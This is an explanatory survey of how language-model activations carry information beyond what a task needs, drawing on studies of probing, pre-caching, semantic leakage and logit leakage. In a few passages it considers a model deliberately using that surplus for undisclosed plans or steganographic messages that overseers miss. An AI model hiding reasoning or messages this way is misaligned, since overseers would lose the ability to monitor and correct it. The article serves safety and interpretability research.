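# Task-Irrelevant Information in Model Activations as a Channel for Hidden Influence

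## What activations are and when the information in them is irrelevant

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. Along the way it produces thousands of intermediate results called activations, each of which is a long list of numbers. Activations usually hold much more information about the input than the task requires. For example, when a model correctly answers "yes" to the question of whether a photograph shows a dog, its activations may also hold the colour of the sofa and the number of people in the room.

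Whether this surplus information matters is an open question in AI safety, since people supervise language models largely by reading what the models write. Readers miss little if the information has no effect on the output, but if it changes the model's answers, or if someone can recover it from outputs that look innocuous, they see only part of what the model passes on. Most methods for studying this question come from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computation.

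### From token to activation and back

Most current language models are transformers. Software first splits the text into units called tokens, which the transformer then processes. A common word is often a single token, while a rarer one takes several. For example, "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026).

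Take the token "Tower" in the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". The model begins by looking up a fixed vector for it, the embedding. At this point the vector holds nothing about Eiffel, and would be the same in a sentence about the Tower of London. It then goes up through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer reads the running vector and adds something to it. That running vector is the residual stream, and there is one at every token position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe a layer's work with an equation that, stripped of its indices, comes to

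new h = h + Attn(h) + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream entering the layer, Attn is the attention step, and h′ is the stream after attention's output is added. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a small network that transforms each position separately. Because every layer adds to the stream, the activation at any layer is the embedding plus the sum of everything the layers below have written. Information stays in that sum unless a layer learns to cancel it by writing its opposite. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026), an Apple study of models that answer questions about images, cites this additive design as one reason why transformers tend not to compress their input as it passes through the layers.

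Attention is the only step that moves information between positions, and it does so only from earlier positions to later ones. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel. A head multiplies the residual stream at every position by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value for that position. It compares the query at "Tower" with the keys at "Tower" and each earlier token, and turns the match scores into weights that add up to one. It then mixes the values using those weights, multiplies the result by one more matrix, and adds it to the stream at "Tower". The stream there can then carry information about Eiffel.

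Information can also travel indirectly. *Thinking Outside the Box* (DeLise and Cromelin, 2026) points out that above the first layer, attention reads activations that already contain a mixture of earlier text, rather than raw tokens. The stream at "in" can therefore pick up information about "Eiffel" from the stream at "Tower" without attending to "Eiffel" itself.

Later text never changes the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the software stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. Information about earlier text stays available as long as its entries remain in the cache. But as *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains, a state produced by one layer can reach only the layers above it, and the top layer's output never enters the cache. In a standard transformer, information from higher layers can return to the bottom layer only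 through the token the model writes.

In the last step, an unembedding matrix converts the final activation into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the software picks either the most probable token or a random one in proportion to the probabilities. It then appends the token to the text and repeats the whole process.

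### The difference in room

The last step, from activation to token, leaves room for far less information. Suppose the residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide and the computer stores each number in 16 bits. One activation then takes up 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most log₂ 128,000 bits, or about 17, so the activation is about 3,900 times larger.

The larger figure measures storage, which is a poor guide to how much information an activation holds. An activation cannot hold more information about a text than the text contains, so after a ten-token prompt it can hold at most 170 bits about that prompt, however wide the vector. A network also cannot use every pattern of bits that fits in its memory. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) adjusted a single input vector until a frozen Llama-3.1-8B,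 whose vectors are 4,096 numbers wide, reproduced a chosen text from it. They recovered about 4,900 bits, which is some 7 per cent of the storage but nearly 300 times what one token can carry. They fitted the vector to each text by optimisation, so an activation that arises in ordinary use may hold much less.

The figure of 17 bits is an upper limit for a single token, and ordinary prose seldom approaches it because most words are partly predictable from the words before them. But a long answer contains many tokens, and an observer who sees the logits gets more information than one who sees only the chosen tokens.

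### Surplus information

A precise definition needs one idea from information theory. The mutual information between two variables, written I(A;B), is the number of bits that knowing one of them tells you, on average, about the other. I(A;B|C) is the same quantity for someone who already knows C. Now let X be the input, Y the correct answer and Z an activation that the model computes from X. Then

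I(Z;X) = I(Z;Y) + I(Z;X|Y)

The left side is all the information the activation holds about the input. The first term on the right is the part that predicts the answer. The last term is the surplus, the information the activation still gives about the input once you know the answer. *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck* (Federici, Dutta and colleagues, 2020) calls it "superfluous information".

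*The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (Fischer, 2020) derives the same split from the chain rule. The information Z carries about X and Y together can be written as either I(Z;Y) + I(Z;X|Y) or I(Z;X) + I(Z;Y|X). The model computed Z from X alone, so Z adds nothing about Y once X is known, and I(Z;Y|X) is zero. Equating the two sums then gives I(Z;X) = I(Z;Y) + I(Z;X|Y).

Suppose there are four equally likely images: a red cube, a red sphere, a blue cube and a blue sphere. The question is "Is it a sphere?" Identifying the image takes 2 bits, while answering the question takes 1, because "yes" and "no" are equally likely. An activation that keeps all the information about the image therefore holds 1 bit that answers the question and 1 bit for the colour. Someone who already knows that the answer is "yes" can still learn from the activation whether the sphere is red or blue.

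| What the activation keeps | Bits about the image | Bits about the answer | Surplus bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Shape only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Colour only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers depend on the images being equally likely. Suppose instead that cubes and spheres are equally common, but three quarters of the spheres are red and three quarters of the cubes are blue. Colour now gives about 0.19 bits of information about shape, so an activation that keeps only the colour holds 0.19 bits about the answer and 0.81 bits of surplus. By the definition, some of the colour information has become relevant, although a person would say that colour has nothing to do with being a sphere. A model that relies on colour will go wrong when it is shown a series of blue spheres. Fedzechkina and colleagues have this kind of failure in mind when they warn against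 basing decisions on information that happens to correlate with the task.

The definition applies only once a task has been specified, because the task determines which information is irrelevant. If the question changes to "Is it red?", the shape becomes irrelevant. If the task is to reproduce the image exactly, Y is X itself, and no information about the image is irrelevant. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) treats reconstruction as the most detailed task possible and every other question about the input as a simplification of it.

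A general-purpose language model does not have one task. Developers train it on a wide variety of text and expect it to answer questions, write captions and deal with follow-ups. The user who asked about the sphere may ask about its colour next, and the model will need the colour information to answer. This is also a difficulty for researchers who work with the information-bottleneck principle, under which a good representation keeps what predicts the target and discards the rest. Fedzechkina and colleagues leave open what the target would be for such a model. Information is therefore irrelevant only relative to a stated question, and a large amount of information irrelevant to one question is not evidence of a fault in the model.

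An activation can also contain information that a particular reader cannot extract. Suppose the model stores the colour in the signs of two numbers, which match for red and differ for blue. If each number on its own is positive as often as negative for either colour, a reader that can only take weighted sums does no better than chance, while one that can multiply the two numbers gets the colour every time. The theory of usable information accounts for this by fixing a family of permitted readers. Almudévar and Ortega define the usable information about Y as the drop in the best achievable prediction loss when a reader from that family is given Z.

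The split above into answer and surplus is exact in theory because ordinary mutual information adds up. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) notes that usable information generally does not. So when experimenters estimate the two parts with a limited reader, as they nearly always do in practice, the parts may not sum to the whole.

### Encoded, used and expressed

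Information is encoded if an observer can recover it from the model's activations, used if it changes the model's computation, and expressed if an observer can recover it from the output. Each of these claims needs separate evidence, and much confusion about activations comes from conflating them.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) stresses the difference between information that can be read from a model's activations and information the model uses. It notes that neuroscientists met the same problem decades ago. The category of an object someone sees can be read from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it. Similarly, a language model's activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

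A model can also use information that its output does not reveal. If a model is shown two objects, each red or blue with even odds, and asked whether their colours match, it needs both colours to work out the answer, but "yes" reveals neither of them. This example also shows a limit of the definition of surplus. The first object's colour, on its own, gives no information about the answer, and knowing the answer still leaves one bit of uncertainty about that colour. The formula therefore counts one bit of surplus in an activation that holds both colours, even though the computation needs both. Surplus in a middle layer may thus be information the model still needs, and only surplus that remains after the computation is clearly unnecessary.

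Expression does require some influence on the output, but the influence can be tiny. If the colour of the sphere moves the logit for "yes" by a hundredth of a point, the answer stays the same, but an observer with precise logits might still recover the colour. Whether such information counts as "used" depends on whether "used" means that it changed the logits or that it changed the answer. Studies differ in which of these they measure.

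### Side channels and steganography

Leakage occurs when someone recovers information from outputs that were not meant to reveal it. It can happen through a side channel, an unintended property of a system's behaviour. The textbook case is a computer that checks a password one character at a time. It takes slightly longer to reject a guess that begins correctly, so an attacker who times the rejections precisely can work out the password character by character.

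Steganography is the practice of hiding a message so that observers don't notice it. For example, a prisoner might write an ordinary-looking letter home in which the first letters of the sentences spell out a request. The sender intends the message to reach the receiver, who usually knows where to look.

Suppose a language model answers "Yes" for red spheres and "Yes." with a full stop for blue ones. The full stop is a side channel if it is an accident of training, and steganography if it is there because it informs another model of the colour. The answers are identical in both cases, so inspecting them cannot show which it is. One would want to know why the pattern exists, for instance whether it disappears when there is no receiver, or when passing on the colour no longer gives the model an advantage in training.

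Whether something is a side channel does not depend on the observer's motives. Fedzechkina and colleagues write that leakage may be "unintentional or malicious", and the malicious case they describe is a user extracting information that the model's owner thought was inaccessible.

### How researchers read and change activations

Researchers usually test whether activations encode a piece of information by training a probe, a small classifier, on activations with known labels, such as red and blue. They then test the probe on activations it has not seen. If it succeeds, the information is available to that kind of classifier. A powerful enough probe can also learn patterns of its own, so careful researchers train a second probe on random labels and report how much better the first one performs, a margin that Barez and colleagues call selectivity.

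The logit lens needs no labels and applies the unembedding matrix, which the model normally uses only after its final layer, to an activation from a middle layer to list the tokens closest to it. Lincroft and colleagues apply it to a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, where it ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the layer-20 activation at "Tower". Middle layers may represent information differently from the final layer, so the tuned lens first applies a translation learned separately for each layer. Both lenses favour information that resembles a next-word prediction and can miss information that the model uses in another form.

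To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change its activations. One way is to add a steering vector, a direction meant to strengthen a concept, to the residual stream. A common way to make one is to average the activations from each of two sets of examples and subtract one average from the other. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) does this with hazards that a model caught and hazards that it missed, scales the difference to length one, and adds a chosen multiple of it while the model runs. If the output shifts as expected, the direction has an effect, though a large enough multiple can also produce effects that never occur in normal operation.

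In ablation, researchers replace part of the activations with zeros or with an average over many inputs, then see what the model can no longer do. A drop in performance suggests that the replaced part mattered. If performance doesn't drop, the part may still have mattered because, as Hu and colleagues note, later components can partly compensate for the damage.

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads to "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome". If rerunning the second prompt with one activation copied from the first run leads to "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the difference between the two answers. The same method works for the coloured shapes. We can copy an activation from the blue-sphere run into the red-sphere run, keep the question "Is it a sphere?", and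 check whether the answer or the logits change.

### Three views of the surplus

Researchers agree that activations contain more information than is needed to produce a given answer, but they disagree about what this implies. Few hold any of the positions below without qualification.

On the first view, the surplus information is harmless. A model that must be ready for any follow-up question has to carry information that most questions don't require, and a well-trained model doesn't use it when it answers. On the second view, the surplus already leaks, even without any plan or purpose. Outputs computed from such rich activations may retain traces of them, which a user or another model may pick up. On the third view, a model could deliberately use the surplus to keep track of something it does not disclose or to pass a message that its overseers fail to notice. All three views could be partly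 true of the same model. Most of its surplus might have no effect, a little might leak, and the model might be able to use the surplus deliberately but not do so.

The views therefore differ mostly on factual questions. One is whether unrelated material in the input changes a model's answers. If it often does, the irrelevant information has an effect, whether or not an observer can recover it from the output. Another is how long information about earlier text lasts in the activations. This matters most for deliberate use, because a hidden plan has to last until it is time to act on it. A third is whether irrelevant information can pass from one model to another, since a trait or message could then persist after the conversation in which it arose. The last is whether anyone can detect the irrelevant information, or remove it without making the model worse at its intended tasks, since a detail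 that is irrelevant now may be needed to answer the next question.

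## The case that surplus information is harmless

On the harmless view, a broadly trained network should be expected to carry surplus information when it answers a narrow question. Some of this information is a by-product of training, and some helps the model prepare for words it has not yet written. Neither kind is a channel on this view, because no one is sending anything and most of the information never reaches the answer. The researchers whose work supports this view mostly had other aims, such as correcting bad habits in interpretability, and few of them claim that surplus information is safe.

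### By-products of training

In the late 2010s, researchers commonly took a probe's success as evidence that a network used the information the probe found. If a probe could read a verb's tense from a network that compared sentences, they presumed the network used tense to compare them. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this inference in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training networks on data in which tense didn't help with the task.

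Their networks had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. MultiNLI, a standard training set for this task, has about 393,000 sentence pairs. The researchers trained networks on only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense never varies in these pairs, so it cannot help a network do the task. The researchers also built similar sets in which every subject, or every object, is singular. For comparison, they trained identical networks on the same number of ordinary MultiNLI pairs. They then froze all the networks and trained probes to read tense or number from each network's representations of new sentences.

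The probes did about equally well on both kinds of network. In one recurrent network, a type that was common before transformers, they identified the tense correctly 82.8 per cent of the time when tense had never varied in training and 82.9 per cent when it had. Guessing would give 50 per cent. For the number of the subject, the figures were 78.8 and 79.5 per cent. Memorised vocabulary cannot explain this, because the words that showed the tense in the probe's test sentences never appeared in its training sentences. The automatic labels used to sort the sentences agreed with the benchmark's own tense labels about 89 per cent of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained in the past-tense training data. But a minority of such sentences would be unlikely to produce the same score as the normal mixture.

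Most of the tense information came from the word embeddings. The networks had started from GloVe, a set of word vectors pretrained on a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead and trained on the full dataset, tense accuracy in the same network fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. That is still better than chance, and again it made little difference whether tense varied in training. The networks therefore learned a little about tense during training, even though the task didn't require it.

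A last experiment replaced language with strings of the letters a and b, and the network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. The researchers then inserted the letter c at a random position in a random half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks encoded less of this noise and did the task just as well, which suggests that networks keep irrelevant details partly because they have spare capacity.

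These were small networks with one task each, and the researchers left transformers to future work. The general finding is more likely to apply to language models than the specific numbers are. Much like GloVe in these experiments, a language model's general training supplies features that matter for some texts, and these appear in the activations whether or not they are relevant to the current question. So if a probe finds the user's mood in the activations while a model is correcting spelling, that alone is no reason to think the model is using the mood to make the corrections.

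### Readable but unused

A by-product might still influence the output, and only an intervention can show whether it does. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) ran such interventions in a setting simple enough that they knew every relevant variable in advance. They trained small transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer to continue strings of balanced brackets such as ([{}]).

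To close a bracket correctly, the model needs the type of the most recent bracket that is still open. The same string can also be described by depth, the number of brackets open at a given point, which runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in the example, and by distance, how far apart two brackets are in the nested structure. The researchers could recover all three from the model. A probe's estimates of depth correlated with the true values at 0.67, and its estimates of distance at only 0.35. The attention pattern clearly identified the open bracket, because in the second layer each closing bracket directed about 98 per cent or more of its attention to its partner.

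The researchers then disabled each one separately. Blocking attention from closing brackets to their partners lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a randomly chosen link lowered it by 1.4. Removing the depth direction from the residual stream had no effect in the harder versions of the task. Removing the two dimensions that best captured distance also had no effect, although removing two random dimensions lowered accuracy by about 20 points. This evidence suggests that the model encoded depth and distance but that its accuracy did not depend on them.

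The appendices complicate that conclusion. Removing the direction for the open bracket from the residual stream also did far less damage than blocking the attention link, so part of the contrast comes from using two different kinds of intervention. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys, attention to the correct partner fell by at least 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. They infer that the attention step probably does use this information. Since the same variable can appear unused in one test and used in another, "unused" in such a study means that one intervention at one place in the network did not change the result.

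Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that a probe can read information from activations that don't affect a model's answer, and can fail to read it from activations that do. They trained a vision transformer, which treats small patches of an image as its tokens, to count up to ten black shapes on a grid. The model takes its answer from one extra token, called CLS, that belongs to no patch. At each layer, they tested whether a probe could read the total count from a token, and whether the answer changed when they replaced that token's activation with the one from an image with a different count.

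| Activation | Can a probe read the count? | Does patching it change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Patches with shapes, middle layers | Poorly | Yes |
| Patches with shapes, final layers | Yes, over 90% | No |
| CLS token, middle layers | Yes, over 90% | No |
| CLS token, final layers | Yes | Yes |

The second row illustrates the harmless view, since the patches hold an accurate count that has no effect on the answer. At the last layer, the count can hardly affect the answer, because the model computes its answer from CLS and no later step uses the patches. Similarly, the output of a language model's top layer never enters the KV cache, so later tokens cannot attend to it.

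The first row suggests the opposite. Take an image with one square and another with the same square and a rectangle. Copying the middle-layer activation at the square from the second run into the first changes the model's count from 1 to 2, even though the square is in both images. The activation must carry some trace of the total, yet a probe could barely find it. The trace was also inexact, since patching in the activations of up to three shapes from a four-shape image never restored a count of 4. When probes are used as detectors, a weak result is therefore poor evidence that the information has no effect.

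*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined cases in which a language model picked the wrong answer from a set of candidates. In one condition, a probe on the final layer could still identify the right answer 74 per cent of the time, about 37 times the rate of chance. This supports the general claim that models leave readable information unused, but the unused information here was what the task required. A model can fail to use relevant information as easily as irrelevant information, so unused information is not necessarily irrelevant.

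### What the text already gives away

Some findings of surplus information may reflect the text more than the model. Suppose a probe can predict from a model's activations that the user is a teenager. If the user mentioned homework and a school dance, a program that only counts words could make the same prediction. The probe may be detecting little more than traces of those words in the activations, rather than a view the model has formed of the user.

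Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring every probe against two reference points. The floor is the score a simple classifier reaches from a basic description of the input, such as counts of words and short runs of letters, without any language model. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. What matters is how much of the gap between them the probe covers:

share of the gap = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

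For example, researchers reported that a probe on Llama-2-70B predicts the coordinates of places around the world with an R² of 0.91, where 1 is perfect. Predicting from the spelling of the names alone gives 0.61, since names in the same region tend to look alike. The probe closes (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or about 77 per cent, of the gap between the spelling result and a perfect score, so most of what spelling cannot explain is present in the activations.

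The result was different for user attributes. In 2024, Chen and colleagues had reported that probes could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B. Their reading probes used activations produced after a prompt that asked the model about the user. Their control probes, which they used for steering, took activations from the end of the user's message. Garg trained classifiers on the wording of the same conversations and compared their accuracy with the published figures for the probes.

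| Attribute | Guessing | Wording alone | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 33% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% | 97% | 95% |

Every reading probe scores within the margin of error of the wording classifier, and every control probe scores slightly below the classifier. This is because the "users" were language models playing people with a given attribute, and they wrote so as to reveal it. Some of the cues in their wording were not about the attribute, since accuracy fell to between 76 and 90 per cent when Garg trained the classifier on conversations written by one model and tested it on those written by another.

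According to Garg, the published scores cannot establish whether the model represents its user. Settling this would require conversations in which the wording does not give the attribute away. Other probes passed the same test easily. One, trained on statements comparing numbers, distinguished true from false statements about Spanish translations with 97 per cent accuracy, while predictions from the wording alone were no better than chance. So probes can sometimes find information in the activations that a simple reading of the text would miss.

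This argument also addresses only half of the worry about surplus information. It undercuts the claim that the model has inferred more about the user than the wording reveals, but the information is still in the activations, where the probe finds the user's age 98 per cent of the time. Anyone who can read the conversation can already get this information from the wording, but someone who sees only the model's answers might learn something new if the answers carried any trace of it.

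### Preparing for later words

Much of what looks irrelevant to the next word may be relevant to the words after it. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) took a single activation from GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and tried to recover the words the model went on to write. In their example, the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in" leads to "New York City". They copied the activation at "in" into an unrelated prompt and let the model continue. With a prompt optimised for the purpose, they correctly predicted the token after next more than 48 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for a baseline based only on which tokens commonly follow each other. They tested only places where the model had got the next token right, so the average over all text may be lower.

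*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for why a model's activations contain information about later words when its immediate task is to predict the next one. In pre-caching, the model computes something irrelevant to the next token because it may help with later ones. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the features that best predict the next token are also the ones that later positions need, so the model prepares for later tokens without sacrificing next-token prediction. For example, if a sentence begins "The Eiffel Tower is in", working out that the topic is Paris helps with both the next word and the rest of the paragraph, so it is a breadcrumb. Working out the tower's height in case it was needed later would be pre-caching.

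Only pre-caching produces surplus relative to the next token, and it can arise from ordinary training. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce its prediction error at every position. Attention carries forward what the model computed at the fifth token, so the error at the twentieth depends partly on that computation, and training also adjusts it to suit the twentieth. Wu and colleagues call a model myopic if its training leaves this adjustment out. A myopic model can still read what it computed at earlier positions, so it can leave breadcrumbs, but its training doesn't reward pre-caching. The difference in prediction error between a myopic model and an ordinary one, which they call the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching helps.

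They first built a task that nearly forces a model to pre-cache. At each position the model receives a number x and a switch. The correct output is x when the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers when it is on. A two-layer transformer struggles to compute ten sines at once, but it can easily compute one at each position, store it, and add up ten stored values when the switch comes on. The sine of the current number is never part of the current answer, so it is surplus when the model stores it.

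The ordinary models learned to store the sines, and probes found them in the first layer's output. This held even when the switch came on only once in a hundred positions, which left a given sine unused with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. In that case the ordinary model's error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero. So training can make a model store information that it will probably never need, because that information is occasionally useful.

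The effect was much smaller in natural language. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in both ways on short passages from web documents. The ordinary model reached a prediction loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40. A third version, which received no information from earlier positions, reached 5.33. Access to earlier text therefore lowered the loss by 2.05, and breadcrumbs alone accounted for 1.93 of that, or 94 per cent. To measure how much preparing for later tokens worsened the ordinary model's next-token predictions, the researchers trained another model that took its past activations from the ordinary one and could devote all its own computation to the next token. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower.

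In the Pythia family, the difference between myopic and ordinary training widened steadily with model size, from 70 million parameters to 2.8 billion, the largest size tested. The researchers had to start these runs from models that had already gone through ordinary training, so the figures are not directly comparable with those for GPT-2. Their largest model is also small by current standards. If the trend continues, today's models pre-cache a good deal more than GPT-2 did, but these results don't show how much more.

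An arithmetic experiment shows some of what pre-caching makes possible. The researchers trained models to multiply numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros. More padding helped the ordinary model, which multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly 99 per cent of the time when each was padded to ten digits, but it reduced the myopic model's accuracy from 39 to 5 per cent. Apparently the ordinary model used the padding positions to work on the problem. This kind of preparation is harmless, but it also means that the visible token at a position need not reflect what the model is computing there.

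Later work on Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, supports breadcrumbs over pre-caching. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) scored features in the model's activations by how strongly they showed signs of pre-caching. It then trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one and checked which features the map used. At every distance, the map relied less on features with higher pre-caching scores. The paper calls this strong evidence that looking ahead comes from overlap between the features useful at different positions. However, a linear map can only use features in their present form, so this test could underestimate the role of stored information that later layers must process first.

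How far ahead a model prepares depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models and compressed their activations over a prompt into a short code. They did the same for the final activation before each generated token, then estimated the mutual information between the two codes. On sentences from an artificial grammar, where nearby tokens largely determine what may come next, the mutual information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. On a puzzle that required finding a route through a network of points, it stayed high along the whole route. In the shorter version of the puzzle, the activations over the prompt held more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, which would fit working backwards from the goal. Because the compression discards detail and the estimates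 are only meaningful relative to one another, they can be used to compare horizons but not to count the bits a model holds about later tokens.

In the same study, some surplus information did not reach the answer. Each puzzle had two correct routes, with no intermediate points in common, and a decoy. After the model gave one correct route, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues checked its earlier activations for information about the other correct route and the decoy. The activations held 6 to 8 times as much information about the unused correct route as about the decoy in short puzzles, and about 1.5 to 1.8 times as much in long ones. This resembles a person considering two ways home and taking one. Once the model has given one route, the other is irrelevant to the answer, but the fact that it would also have been a good answer is enough to explain its presence.

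### When a later prompt asks for it

The main objection to this argument is that information unused for one question remains in the KV cache for the next. The stored sines are an example, because all of them were available even though most were never used.

Ravichander and colleagues limit their criticism to the use of probes as evidence of what a network relied on for the task it learned. They note that when someone uses the same representations for something else, a probe can be informative about what they contain, however it got there. A general-purpose model uses its activations in new ways with every message. The transplants by Pal and colleagues are an extreme case, in which a prompt unrelated to the original text brought out what a single activation held.

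Defenders of the harmless view can reply that the information a later prompt draws out was usually available in the earlier messages anyway. As long as those messages are in view, a user who wants to know the colour of a sphere can look at the picture, and the model's stored copy reveals nothing more. The request is also visible, so anyone who supervises the model by reading its conversations will see both the question and the answer.

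The reply is strongest when the person asking also supplied the text. It is weaker when a company has given the model confidential instructions, or when the context includes one person's document and someone else asks the questions. In those cases the information is harmless only if the model declines to reveal it, even if it hasn't affected earlier answers. The reply is also weaker when the model adds its own knowledge. A patient's list of symptoms can imply a diagnosis the patient may not know, and activations that encode that diagnosis contain information the patient could not have found in the text.

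Both parts of the reply also assume that the information reaches the output only when someone asks for it. If unrelated material in the context shifts the model's answers or leaves traces in them that an observer can decode, the transcript contains no request for a supervisor to notice.

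## The case that surplus information already leaks into outputs

Several studies have found that some surplus information leaks into a model's outputs even when nobody asks for it. In each study, an observer who saw only the model's answers, or the scores behind them, could infer something about the input that the request did not call for. In some experiments, the models had instructions to keep that information secret. These findings count against the view that surplus information is harmless, because that view depends on the information staying inside the model until someone asks for it.

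### Semantic leakage

The most visible leaks occur in ordinary text. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024) introduced the term "semantic leakage" for generated text that picks up associations from irrelevant words in the prompt. For example, GPT-4o completed "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" with "eucalyptus leaves", which koalas eat but people generally don't. Someone who saw only the answer could make a good guess at the animal in the prompt.

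An irrelevant concept can affect what a model writes about a person even when the concept describes someone else. Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested this in *Guilt by Association* with prompts such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". They measured how often a model's answer was closer in meaning to the irrelevant concept than its answer to the same question without the first sentence. Without leakage, this would happen 50 per cent of the time. The rate was above 50 per cent in all nine models they tested, and four models leaked more when the two sentences were about different people than when they were about the same person. So leakage can't be explained entirely by the model reading too much into a clue about the person's character.

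Chen and colleagues found a similar effect in next-token probabilities. They gave four base models (models not trained as assistants) sentences about places, jobs and hobbies associated with gender stereotypes. The models shifted towards "she" as the next word when a sentence described someone shopping at a cosmetics store, and also when the person only walked past the store. On average, a passing mention had 81 per cent of the effect of direct involvement.

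Terra Blevins, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, suggests in Northeastern University's *Why and how AI chatbots are leaking our own information* that semantic leakage and social bias probably both come from correlations that a model learns from its training data. If so, this kind of leakage can occur even when there is no secret to reveal and no purpose behind it.

### The scores behind a one-word answer

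Fedzechkina and colleagues investigated whether and where surplus information disappears in a model. Guided by the information-bottleneck principle, they used yes-or-no questions about images. The answer holds at most one bit, so nearly all the information in the image is surplus.

Three open vision-language models received an image and a question to answer in one word, such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" Some images were computer-generated scenes of three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours, two sizes and two materials. The others were everyday photographs. Each question about an object in a generated scene named its shape and only as many other attributes as were needed to single it out. In 84 per cent of cases, the question named at most one other attribute, leaving at least two of colour, size and material unmentioned.

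The researchers then trained probes to recover facts about the image from what the model had computed just before it wrote its first word. Some probes read the residual stream. Others read a trajectory, the scores for "yes" and "no" that a tuned lens extracts at every layer. The rest read only final logits, either the top two, which belong to "yes" and "no", or larger sets. A trajectory has two numbers per layer, so the fairest comparison is with the same number of final logits, between 66 and 82 depending on the model. Because many commercial interfaces reveal only the top 20 logits, the researchers repeated the test with the rest hidden.

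These are the results for one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B:

| What the probe reads | Colour of the object | Size of the object | Average error in counting the other objects | Is there a person in the photograph? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 12% | 50% | 2.00 | 50% |
| Residual stream, best layer | 85% | 89% | 0.60 | 94% |
| Trajectory of "yes" and "no" | 62% | 81% | 1.13 | 75% |
| Top 2 final logits | 14% | 56% | 1.78 | 50% |
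| Final logits, as many as in the trajectory | 85% | 81% | 1.27 | 73% |
| The same set with only 20 visible | 45% | 66% | 1.58 | 52% |

A larger set of logits reveals the object's colour as well as the residual stream does, although the two logits that decide the answer reveal hardly anything about it. Most of the extra logits are for words other than "yes" and "no" that the model is unlikely to write. According to Fedzechkina and colleagues, attributes such as colour do not in practice change the probability that the model answers "yes".

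The colour and size figures combine questions that mention the attribute with questions that do not. When the researchers separated the two, mentioned attributes were easier to recover, so the top logits favour what the question was about. But probes could also recover unmentioned attributes. The probes beat chance with only the 10 to 13 logits for different spellings of "yes" and "no", and reached high accuracy with about half as many logits as the model has layers.

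Less information about the background reaches the logits. A probe on the larger set of logits miscounted the other objects by 1.27 on average, about twice the error from the residual stream. When the question about a photograph concerned something else, a probe on the same number of logits could tell whether a person was present with 73 per cent accuracy, which rose to 92 per cent with about 500 logits. The comparison with trajectories also depends on the probe. When the researchers replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, accuracy on the trajectory rose from 75 to 90 per cent, well above the 73 per cent from the same number of final logits.

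The results with 20 visible logits matter most for commercial systems. The probe still recovers the object's colour much more often than guessing would, but it detects a person in the background only 52 per cent of the time. For the other two models, the rates were 53 and 54 per cent. An interface of this kind therefore mostly leaks information about the object the user asked about.

Someone who sees only the word "Yes" learns much less. Fedzechkina and colleagues argue that an observer could estimate the logits by asking the same question many times, since the model picks words in proportion to their probabilities. This works in principle, but a word with a probability of one in a million appears only about once in a million replies. Their experiments used the logits directly, so the results do not show how much an observer could learn from a practical number of replies.

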